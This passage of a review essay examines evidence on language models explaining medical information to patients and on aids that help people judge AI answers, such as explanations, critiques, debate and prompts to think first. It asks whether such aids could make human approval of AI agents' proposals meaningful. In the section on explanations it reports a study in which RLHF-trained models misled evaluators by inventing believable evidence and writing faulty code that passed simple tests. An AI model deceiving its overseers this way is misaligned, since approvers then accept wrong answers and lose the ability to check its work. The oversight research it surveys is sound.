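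| Bert and colleagues, second study | 791 medical and nursing students | Invented discharge letter | Median of 4 out of 6, compared with 3 |
| Koç and colleagues | 122 patients before a procedure | Consent form | 82.9% correct, compared with 77.3% |

The gain was smallest, at 5.6 points, in the study of patients facing a procedure. One likely reason is that the standard consent form was already meant for patients, and those who read it got 77% right. Doctors write scan reports and discharge notes largely for other doctors, so almost any plain version should help a layperson. None of the four studies compared the model's text with a plain-language version by a skilled human writer, so they can't show whether the model explains better than a person would.

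The studies also have weaknesses. In the Turkish study, the difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.04), but not for any single procedure. Bert and colleagues assigned people by whether their age was odd or even, which isn't random, though it probably produced similar groups.

2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports that only 553 of the 1,039 people enrolled in the study by Kumar and colleagues finished it, and that dropouts were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Each person read both kinds of note, so the dropouts couldn't make the readers of one kind differ from the readers of the other. But the rewritten notes helped Black and Hispanic participants and people with less health knowledge most, so the average benefit might have been higher if everyone had stayed.

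Bert and colleagues also found that the gap between lay readers and professionals was smaller with the rewritten letter. With the original, the median score was 1 out of 5 for people without a healthcare background and 3 for people with one. With the rewrite, the medians were 3.5 and 4. Yet the two letters scored about the same on a standard readability formula (49.9 for the original and 48.6 for the rewrite, where higher is easier). Studies that report only readability scores could therefore miss a gain in understanding.

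Rewriting helped less when the ideas themselves were difficult. For pathology reports, Stephan and colleagues found that scores rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%, which wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that abstract diagnostic categories are hard to put into everyday language. Rewriting the Italian letter also made no clear difference to whether readers could find the date of their next appointment, presumably because a date needs little explanation.

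### Errors and omissions

Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each of the five documents ten times, checked the results against a list of the original's medical content, and found nothing missing. But independent experts didn't check the meaning of every version, and checking against a list can miss a change in emphasis. If "possible fracture" became "fracture", someone looking only for a mention of the fracture would count it as present.

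Koç and colleagues also found no invented statements or omissions in their consent forms, although one form had shrunk from 1,570 words to 481. Much of the original may have been repetition or legal wording, but a cut that large needs a careful check by someone who knows which details could change a patient's decision.

In the Italian study, two of the researchers, both doctors, judged that the model had added nothing unsupported. They agreed about accuracy in 82% of their assessments, which measures their consistency but not the model's error rate.

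*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, most of which had experts rate a model's text and didn't test patients. In one, spinal surgeons assessed ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions. Of the surgeons, 97% rated the answers as very understandable, but 1.3% of the answers contained serious medical errors, and the answers covered only 48% of the content of the standard consent form. A chatbot that only answers questions may never mention a risk the patient hasn't thought of, even if every answer is correct. In another study, two chatbots answered questions about eye conditions, and both lacked information on adverse events.

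Patients may not notice such problems. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that specialists generally judged ChatGPT's simplified consent material more critically than people without medical training did. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

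Simplifying a consent document can also weaken its warnings. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study in which a model edited consent documents for liver surgery. The edits shortened the sentences and improved readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before.

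Most of these studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were several generations old by late 2026. Current models probably make fewer factual errors, but it is less clear that they are better at choosing what to leave out, because that depends on the instructions and on what the patient needs to know.

### Chatbots with patients who face a procedure

Having a doctor listen is the clearest way to measure a model's errors in a real consultation. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, 36 patients awaiting hip replacement first heard a doctor's explanation. The doctor then answered 12 patients' questions directly. For the other 24, the doctor typed their questions into GPT-4o and read its answers aloud. Half of these 24 patients had the ordinary model, and half had a version instructed to use only the hospital's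 document about the operation.

Doctors judged 15 of the ordinary model's 39 answers (38%) to be at least partly invented or wrong, compared with 5 of 52 (10%) for the version tied to the hospital's document. They corrected the errors before the session ended. Patients also asked more questions when the model answered, but the researchers assigned the first 12 patients to the doctor, the next 12 to the ordinary model and the last 12 to the hospital-based version. Changes in how the doctors ran the sessions could therefore explain part of the difference. Patients with the hospital-based version felt better informed than those with the ordinary one, but nobody tested what they had learned.

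*Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a larger randomized trial with the same gap, involving 130 surgical patients in Singapore. Half used a chatbot that drew on the hospital's consent materials and then had the usual consultation about anesthesia, while the others had only the consultation. Afterwards, the two groups rated their understanding of the risks almost equally on a five-point scale (difference −0.03, 90% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.13).

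Despite its title, the trial measured whether patients felt they understood rather than what they knew, and everyone had spoken to a clinician before giving the main ratings. Patients who had used only the chatbot gave ratings that weren't significantly different from those the comparison group gave after its consultation. Clinicians found inaccuracies, all minor or moderate, in the documentation for 16.9% of encounters, but this isn't the rate of errors in what the chatbot told patients.

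One of the randomized trials that Dababneh and colleagues describe, by Aydin and colleagues, did find better comprehension. Patients who could ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks significantly better than those who had a doctor's explanation. The review gives the p-value (below 0.001) but not the scores, so the gain could be small or large.

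In a second trial, some men used ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation. Clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for men who hadn't used it. This is weak evidence, since clinicians are poor judges of what patients have understood. The third trial, *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, found less anxiety and more satisfaction among patients who had ChatGPT's help. *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* reports that this trial had 60 patients and that surgeons interpreted the model's answers for them.

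Tests with real patients still provide very little evidence on AI tools for consent to one procedure, and even less on tools for choosing between options. Koliou and colleagues write that direct evidence on consent with AI "remains limited to simulations and document analyses", which slightly overstates the gap, given the trials by Aydin and Koç. *Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making*, a trial registered in 2023, set out to compare a language-model chatbot with decision aid booklets for people with cataracts. That is the right comparison, but the registry entry has no results.

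A decision aid for juvenile arthritis written by a language model has reached only the feasibility stage. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, specialists rated most of its output acceptably safe but rated its factual consistency lower. Its treatment recommendations often differed from theirs.

Patients may also value a person's involvement for reasons unrelated to understanding. Most patients in the Berlin study said they would prefer a human clinician who gave less accurate information to a more accurate AI system working alone. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomized British study in which people judged a written consent discussion. When the researchers attributed the discussion to an AI system, 59.5% were satisfied, compared with more than 93% when they attributed it to a junior doctor or surgeon.

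### How an automated teach-back loop works

A rewritten leaflet explains but doesn't check. In automated teach-back, a model would do both. Suppose a clinic sets up such a system for women choosing between mastectomy and lumpectomy:

1. Clinicians list the points a patient must be able to express, for instance that survival is the same, that cancer is slightly more likely to return in the breast after a lumpectomy, and that radiation usually follows a lumpectomy.
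2. The model explains the choice and asks the patient to describe it in her own words.
3. It compares her answer with the list and marks each point as correct, missing or wrong.
4. It explains the missing or wrong points again, in different words, and asks a new question about each.
5. It stops when every point is correct. After a set number of failed attempts, it passes the conversation to a clinician.

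If the patient writes that she can have radiation and keep her breast, or have the breast removed and live longer, the model should mark the radiation point correct, the survival point wrong and the recurrence point missing. This is teach-to-goal, but the patient answers in her own words instead of taking a true-or-false quiz, so she can't pass by guessing.

The list has to come from a source other than the model's explanation. If the model wrongly told the patient that mastectomy improves survival and then graded her against that explanation, she would pass by repeating the error. The mistranslated liver question in Botswana caused a similar problem because the answer key was wrong.

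Models can also write the questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from consent forms for cancer trials. More than 85% of the questions agreed with human annotations. At 85%, the model and the annotators would disagree on one or two questions in a ten-question quiz. The model made errors when it went beyond the source text, so a clinician would need to check the questions once before the clinic used them with many patients.

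### How well a model grades the answers

No study described here measured how well a model grades patients' teach-back. The closest evidence comes from *How does AI-generated assessment compare to expert assessment in simulation-based experiences*, in which an AI system and a human expert graded trainees' practice interviews about weight, using an 11-item checklist much like the list of required points. In the first round, which covered 31 transcripts, agreement was very good on eight items. On each of the other three, the two graders agreed on 68% to 74% of transcripts, and the AI system was more lenient.

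One item required trainees to acknowledge that managing weight is complex. The AI system gave credit to 25 of the 31 transcripts (80.7%) and the human to 18 (58.1%), so the AI system passed at least seven of the 13 that the human failed. It had accepted any general remark about difficulty, while the human wanted specific causes. The researchers then revised the instructions to include examples of good answers.

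In teach-back, passing a wrong answer is worse than failing a right one, which takes another minute of the patient's time. When the grader passes a wrong answer, the loop ends while the patient still misunderstands, and the record shows a pass. A lenient grader might accept "there are some risks" from a patient who doesn't know a single one. A clinic would therefore need to know how many wrong answers the grader passes, which an overall agreement rate can hide if most answers are correct.

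Spoken answers add another source of error. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, a review, cites word error rates of 10% to 15% for speech recognition in structured clinical conversations and argues that this is accurate enough to assess meaning. That will often be true, but dropping "not" from "I should not stop the tablets" reverses the answer. The system could guard against this by showing patients the transcript before grading it.

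Developers have also begun to use simulated patients to test and train models that explain medical information. *DischargeSim* (2025) has a model explain a hospital stay to simulated patients with different levels of literacy and then tests their comprehension. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a small model that was trained first on artificial conversations and then with rewards when simulated patients did well on comprehension tests.

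Using simulated patients avoids the cost of recruiting people, but they may understand too easily. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models playing patients with 99 real people. All four overestimated how easily people could find information. On several factual questions, one model almost always reported finding the answer, while most people said the information wasn't clear or they didn't know. An explainer trained on simulated patients like these could learn to stop explaining before real patients understand.

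### Better understanding or cheaper explanation

No published trial appears to have tested whether unhurried, tailored explanations from a language model can raise understanding above the level reached with good decision aids or human teach-back. There is better evidence that software can save staff time. In Singapore, the chatbot cut consultation and documentation time by 19.3 minutes per patient, though some of that saving came from writing records. In the vasectomy trial, consultations took 7.7 minutes with ChatGPT and 10.6 without it.

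A simpler chatbot can also replace some of a counselor's work. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* reports a randomized trial in which patients eligible for genetic testing received education from either a chatbot or the usual service. Similar shares completed testing (12.3% and 13.6%), and only eight of the patients who started the chat asked to see a genetic counselor. But these figures don't show whether patients understood the test.

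Software may improve understanding as well as save money. In the study by Sudore and colleagues, staff kept explaining until people passed, and nearly all the older adults eventually did. Software could make that much repetition affordable in ordinary care. It could also explain a missing idea, such as what a placebo is, only to the people who need it, and test people again a month later, when many will have forgotten what they learned.

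Patients' willingness to take part would still be limited. In the genetic testing trial, 31% of the chatbot group began the education before testing. In the German study, about a quarter of participants didn't complete the comprehension questions, even though they had only one document to read. More rounds of questions might raise scores among those who stay but drive others away, so a trial should count everyone who was offered the tool.

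Researchers could test whether teach-back with a model raises the plateau in understanding or reaches the same plateau with less staff time. They would give everyone the same good decision aid and randomize them to nothing more, teach-back with a clinician, or teach-back with a model. A few weeks later, someone who didn't know the groups would test them with new questions, including some that required them to apply the facts to their own case. If the model's group did better than the clinician's, the model's patience and tailoring would have raised the plateau. If the two groups scored about the same, the benefit would be any staff time saved.

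## Experiments in which people judge an AI's answers with help

In most of the trials described so far, people had to learn facts that clinicians had already checked. Approving an AI system's proposal is harder, because the proposal may be wrong. In some experiments that come close to this situation, a person sees an answer from an AI system that usually has more knowledge of the subject than they do, gets help judging it, and then accepts or rejects it. The researchers know the right answer and make sure the AI is sometimes wrong.

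These experiments mainly address overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines this as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. Most remedies either get people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. If an AI is right 90 times in 100, an approver who accepts everything without reading it scores 90%. Another approver who catches all ten errors but also rejects 15 good answers scores only 85%. Measuring separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones is therefore more informative. If an aid raises both rates by the same amount, people trust the AI more but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

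### Explanations from the AI

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

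| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| A case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided case made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With the two-sided case, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided case improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the summary also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, by smaller amounts.

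The seven-point fall in wrong answers accepted is also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a seven-point rise to a 21-point fall. People shown the two-sided case still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

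One recent experiment had a much better result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, while seeing an AI's answer. Those who also saw the AI's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the AI was right, agreement with it rose from 62.5% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, the share who still reached the right answer rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 20 people, but a 24-point gain is still large.

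The kind of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who can't do the physics can't check an explanation this way and has to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

Training can make wrong answers sound more convincing. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for winning approval even when its answer is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after such training. In the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each piece of code.

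The training barely changed how often the models were right. But on the passage questions, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For code, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. The trained models made up more believable evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

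### Written critiques of the answer

A critique points out what may be wrong with an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early study in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model called CriticGPT caught more planted bugs in code than paid human reviewers. That result measures how good the critic is, but a person who reads a critique still has to decide whether to believe it.

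A larger set of experiments tested how much of an AI fact-checker's output people should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker had searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict with a confidence score. One group saw none of this output, and nine others saw different parts of it. The groups averaged 72 people.

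The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of them, while people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other version produced a significant gain.

The reason is that adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right but harmed them when it was wrong, and the harm largely cancelled the benefit. When the verdict was right, people's accuracy was 71.3% without help, 79.3% with the evidence alone, and 86% with the reasoning and verdict added. When it was wrong, the evidence alone hardly changed accuracy (61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence), and adding the reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group.

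In a later round, participants from the same pool had more experience, and unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Even the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hardest sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy. Decision aids also tend to add less for people who already know more, but seldom leave them worse off.

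People can also write the critiques themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%. When people critiqued the model's critique instead, they reached 56.3%, so the extra layer added only about three points.

### Debate between two AIs

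In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and so is wrong about half the time.

The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The claims concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited 507 people over five experiments and deliberately included about equal numbers who started with true and false beliefs about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in a single exchange, and chose again.

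Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Random guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average. The percentages imply that 92 people were in the debate group and 80 were in the single-adviser group. With groups of that size, chance could plausibly explain both the final 57.6% and its lead over the single-adviser group.

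Combining several people's answers by vote seemed to help more. Groups that voted after reading a debate rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, and the participant could question them. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over another 448 sessions in which they consulted a single adviser instead.

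The single adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Based on the published breakdown, people ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. In 140 sessions, the adviser wrongly contradicted someone's correct first judgment, and about half of those people switched to the wrong answer.

Other studies found less benefit from hearing both sides. In the fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues showed one group two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which neither helped nor hurt. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question an older GPT model about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the other group's. They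 did better on the questions the model got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

The length of the exchange may explain part of the difference, since both studies with good results used three rounds and the other two used one. The choice of comparison also matters. An adviser that argues for a random side is much less useful than one that gives its best answer, and a system seeking approval would normally give its best answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model's best answer. The 2026 study again used an adviser arguing for a random side as its comparison.

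Debate has also worked best where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, as in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. As Carro and colleagues describe it, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But with a single adviser, the same study found that judges agreed more often and became less accurate as the adviser got stronger.

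### Prompts that make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions make people think for themselves before they can accept an AI system's output, for example by having them commit to a decision before they see the AI's advice. Of the methods in this research, they are the most similar to teach-back. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. The ones that worked best were also often the ones people found most frustrating.

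*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on material very close to a proposal. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's step-by-step plans for five writing tasks, together with the draft that followed from each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error. For example, the plan for tidying up a city council's minutes left out an essential step.

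After a first look at the plan and draft, one group answered a question about what the AI must have assumed in choosing a step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

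People prompted to consider the AI's assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those prompted to consider the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore correct only about how the groups ranked. Participants rated the what-if prompt as more helpful.

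A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, contradicts the raw results, most likely because it treated inaccurate feedback as accurate. It ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of the raw order. It also shows people as more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. In this analysis, the group given the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with the group given no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). If the analysis did reverse accurate and inaccurate feedback, this odds ratio is evidence that the prompt helped, but the researchers would need to confirm the error.

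Unlike teach-back, the prompts that Ghosh and colleagues designed have no right or wrong answers, so someone who misread the plan could give a mistaken reply and not be corrected.

Prompts meant to guide people's attention can misdirect it. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each, with AI answers that were right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also had a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as what a key Lojban word means. They did no better than the others, and in the first of two waves they did slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson to something useful.

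Doing research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites work in which prompts to think worsened automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors.

### People with help compared with the AI alone

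If people with help are less accurate than the AI alone, their approval makes decisions worse on average. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that this is common. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, it covered 106 experimental studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to be less accurate at making decisions but better at creating content. They did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

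The newer experiments only partly fit that pattern. The table shows overall accuracy in five of them. People without the extra help still saw the AI's answer or talked to it, except in the fact-checking experiment, where they worked alone. The AI's 60% on the LSAT questions was calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | AI alone | People without the extra help | People with help | Help given |
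|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 50% | 53.8% | 60.4% | Case for and against |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 60% | 48.5% | 72.5% | AI explanation |
| Jain and colleagues, hardest sentences | 60.5% | 69.3% | 73.3% | Evidence only |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 69% | 73% | Arguments for both answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 75% | 74% | 73% | Questions to research |

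People with help did better than the AI when it was right 50% to 60% of the time, but not when it was right 75% of the time. On the LSAT questions, people with help did better than the AI even though people who saw only its answer were less accurate than it was. Still, researchers set the AI's accuracy in most of these experiments by choosing the questions, and we can't tell from five results on different tasks how accurate the AI must be before the advantage disappears.

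One way around the problem is to ask people only about cases where they can add something. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict whenever it was confident and settled the rest by a majority vote of people who had evidence. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This approach depends on the AI tending to be less confident when it is wrong, as it was here.

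Experiments also contain far more wrong answers than a good AI system would give. Suppose a system's proposals are right 95 times in 100, and an approver accepts 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones, as people did with the two-sided case. This approver would reject two or three of the five wrong proposals and about 30 of the 95 right ones. People who knew that the system was usually right would probably accept more proposals, both right and wrong.

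### Whether understanding helps people reject wrong answers

Trials of decision aids and teach-back test whether people know the facts they were given, while the experiments in this section test whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Someone can do either without the other. A reader who follows every step of a mistaken explanation may get full marks on a quiz about it and still accept the wrong answer. Another may understand little of the explanation but notice that it contradicts itself, and rightly reject it.

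None of the experiments described here gave people a factual test on what the AI had told them and then compared their scores with how well they rejected wrong answers. These experiments therefore can't show whether people who understand more are better at rejecting wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues asked people about their understanding of each plan, but their main analyses don't relate the replies to whether people caught the errors.

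Palod and colleagues come closest, although they measured how much people felt they understood. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. Feeling that they understood seems to have made people more willing to accept answers but not more accurate. With the two-sided case, however, people were more accurate when they found it helpful (64.0% compared with 50.9%).

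Carro and colleagues tested something closer to real understanding by showing a separate group a debate on one claim, then asking them about a different claim that depended on the same fact. For example, someone who learned from a debate about US policy that supersonic airliners once flew should be able to work out that a crash in 2000 could have involved a commercial flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who judged the claim they had just seen debated. But the interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to chance.

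Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in that study than feeling informed usually is to understanding in medicine. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% sure of their answer. But they were that sure of only 27.6% of their answers.

The conversations that Recchia and colleagues recorded give some idea of how people catch errors. In their first study, participants reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. Scores on a numeracy test correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.25).

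Researchers could test whether understanding AI proposals helps people judge them by giving people proposals with planted errors and randomly assigning half the participants to teach-back with correction. Everyone would then take a quiz on what each proposal said before accepting or rejecting it. If teach-back raised quiz scores but people accepted just as many faulty proposals, understanding a proposal would not be enough to judge it. The tutor would have to correct only misreadings of the proposal, because pointing out the planted errors would be judging the proposal for the participant.

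## Whether such tools could make approval of AI proposals meaningful

AI agents now search inboxes, write files, change who can open a document and send messages. Many stop to ask a person before a consequential step, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. One request can also set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026). The AI system that recommends an action is the proposer, and the person whose consent it needs is the approver. A hopeful argument for giving approvers the tools that patients have runs as follows:

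1. Decision aids and teach-back raise people's knowledge of the facts they receive.
2. Someone can reduce an AI system's proposal to facts of that kind.
3. The facts the approver receives are true and complete.
4. Someone with no stake in a pass sets the test.
5. The approver has time to use the tools.
6. So the approval can be meaningful.

The trials support the starting point well, although people who have used a decision aid still get about three in ten questions wrong. The other premises mostly hold in medicine too. A woman with breast cancer may be choosing between only two operations, for example, and researchers have followed many women after each. Her surgeon knows the right answers, the IPDAS standards specify what an aid should include, and one aid serves every woman who faces the same choice. An AI proposal may have none of these advantages.

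### How much an approver has to understand

Whether an approval is meaningful depends partly on how much the person approving must understand. Philosophers have debated this for medical consent, which they call valid if it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the patient. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) compares three positions.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, define informed consent as autonomous authorization. The patient must authorize the treatment intentionally, with substantial understanding, and largely free of control by others. The understanding can come from anywhere, so a patient who is a doctor may need no explanation of an operation. A patient who merely submits to a doctor, as a child submits to a school principal, hasn't authorized the treatment.

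Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that consent depends on successful communication. Dougherty reads them as requiring the doctor to disclose the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient to understand this information. They also argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always better.

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require much less. People must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. In one of their examples, a man with advanced lung cancer joins an early vaccine trial after his doctor has carefully explained the risks. A week later he says he is sure it's safe, because she is a doctor. By their standard his consent can still be valid, since he knew what she was going to do.

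An approver who knew which settings an agent would change could meet that minimal standard even if she had no idea what the changes would lead to. But these theories deal mainly with people who consent to something that will happen to themselves. Many approvers decide for others, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent covers bystanders who never dealt with the agent. A low standard is easier to accept when the person who misunderstands also bears the harm. Faden and Beauchamp's standard fits better when someone approves on behalf of a city.

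*Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives protection as the simplest reason for letting a non-expert veto an expert's proposal. Patients usually know their own good better than doctors do, and a veto guards against careless or overconfident experts. A person approving AI proposals can offer similar protection only if she understands what a plan would do, and to whom, well enough to refuse an unacceptable one.

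### A decision aid for an ambulance plan

Suppose an AI system proposes a new dispatch policy for a city. Dispatchers now send the nearest free ambulance to every call. Under the proposal, four ambulances would take only life-threatening calls, and software would decide where they wait. The deputy head of the ambulance service has to approve or refuse. (The city and all the figures are invented.) Her decision aid might include this table:

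| | Keep the present policy | Adopt the proposal | Adopt it at night only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls reached within 8 minutes | 70 in 100 | 78 in 100 | 72 in 100 |
| Less urgent calls that wait more than 40 minutes | 10 in 100 | 16 in 100 | 12 in 100 |
| Time needed to go back to the old policy | None | One day | One day |
| Source of the figures | Last year's records | The AI system's simulation | The AI system's simulation |

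It would also have a values exercise. She would mark where she stands between "Reaching the most serious calls sooner matters most" and "Nobody should have to wait much longer than now". Then she would answer three teach-back questions in her own words:

- **What would you tell a resident with a broken wrist about her wait?** She is more likely to wait over 40 minutes: the chance rises from 10 in 100 to 16 in 100.
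- **A councillor asks whether every life-threatening call will now get help within eight minutes. What do you answer?** No. It will still take longer for 22 in 100, compared with 30 in 100 now.
- **How sure are we of the figures, and what can we do if they are wrong?** They come from a simulation, and staff can restore the old policy within a day.

These questions are reasonable because she has to apply the facts to answer them, and the last one tests whether she has mistaken a forecast for a measurement. But she could answer all three correctly and still miss several problems with the plan.

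The averages may hide a district where service gets worse. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 10,000 life-threatening calls a year come from the north. Ambulances now reach 60 in 100 of those calls within eight minutes, but under the plan they would reach 45. Elsewhere the figure would rise from about 71 to about 82, so the citywide figure of 78 would still be correct.

The target itself may also cause harm. If the software's score counts only calls reached within eight minutes, a nine-minute response scores no better than a 20-minute one. Someone who now waits nine minutes for help with a heart attack might wait 20, and the score could still improve.

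The table also doesn't show that a caller who is having a stroke but speaks little English might end up in the slower queue. And it may leave out a better option, such as moving a shift change so that fewer crews go off duty at the busiest hour.

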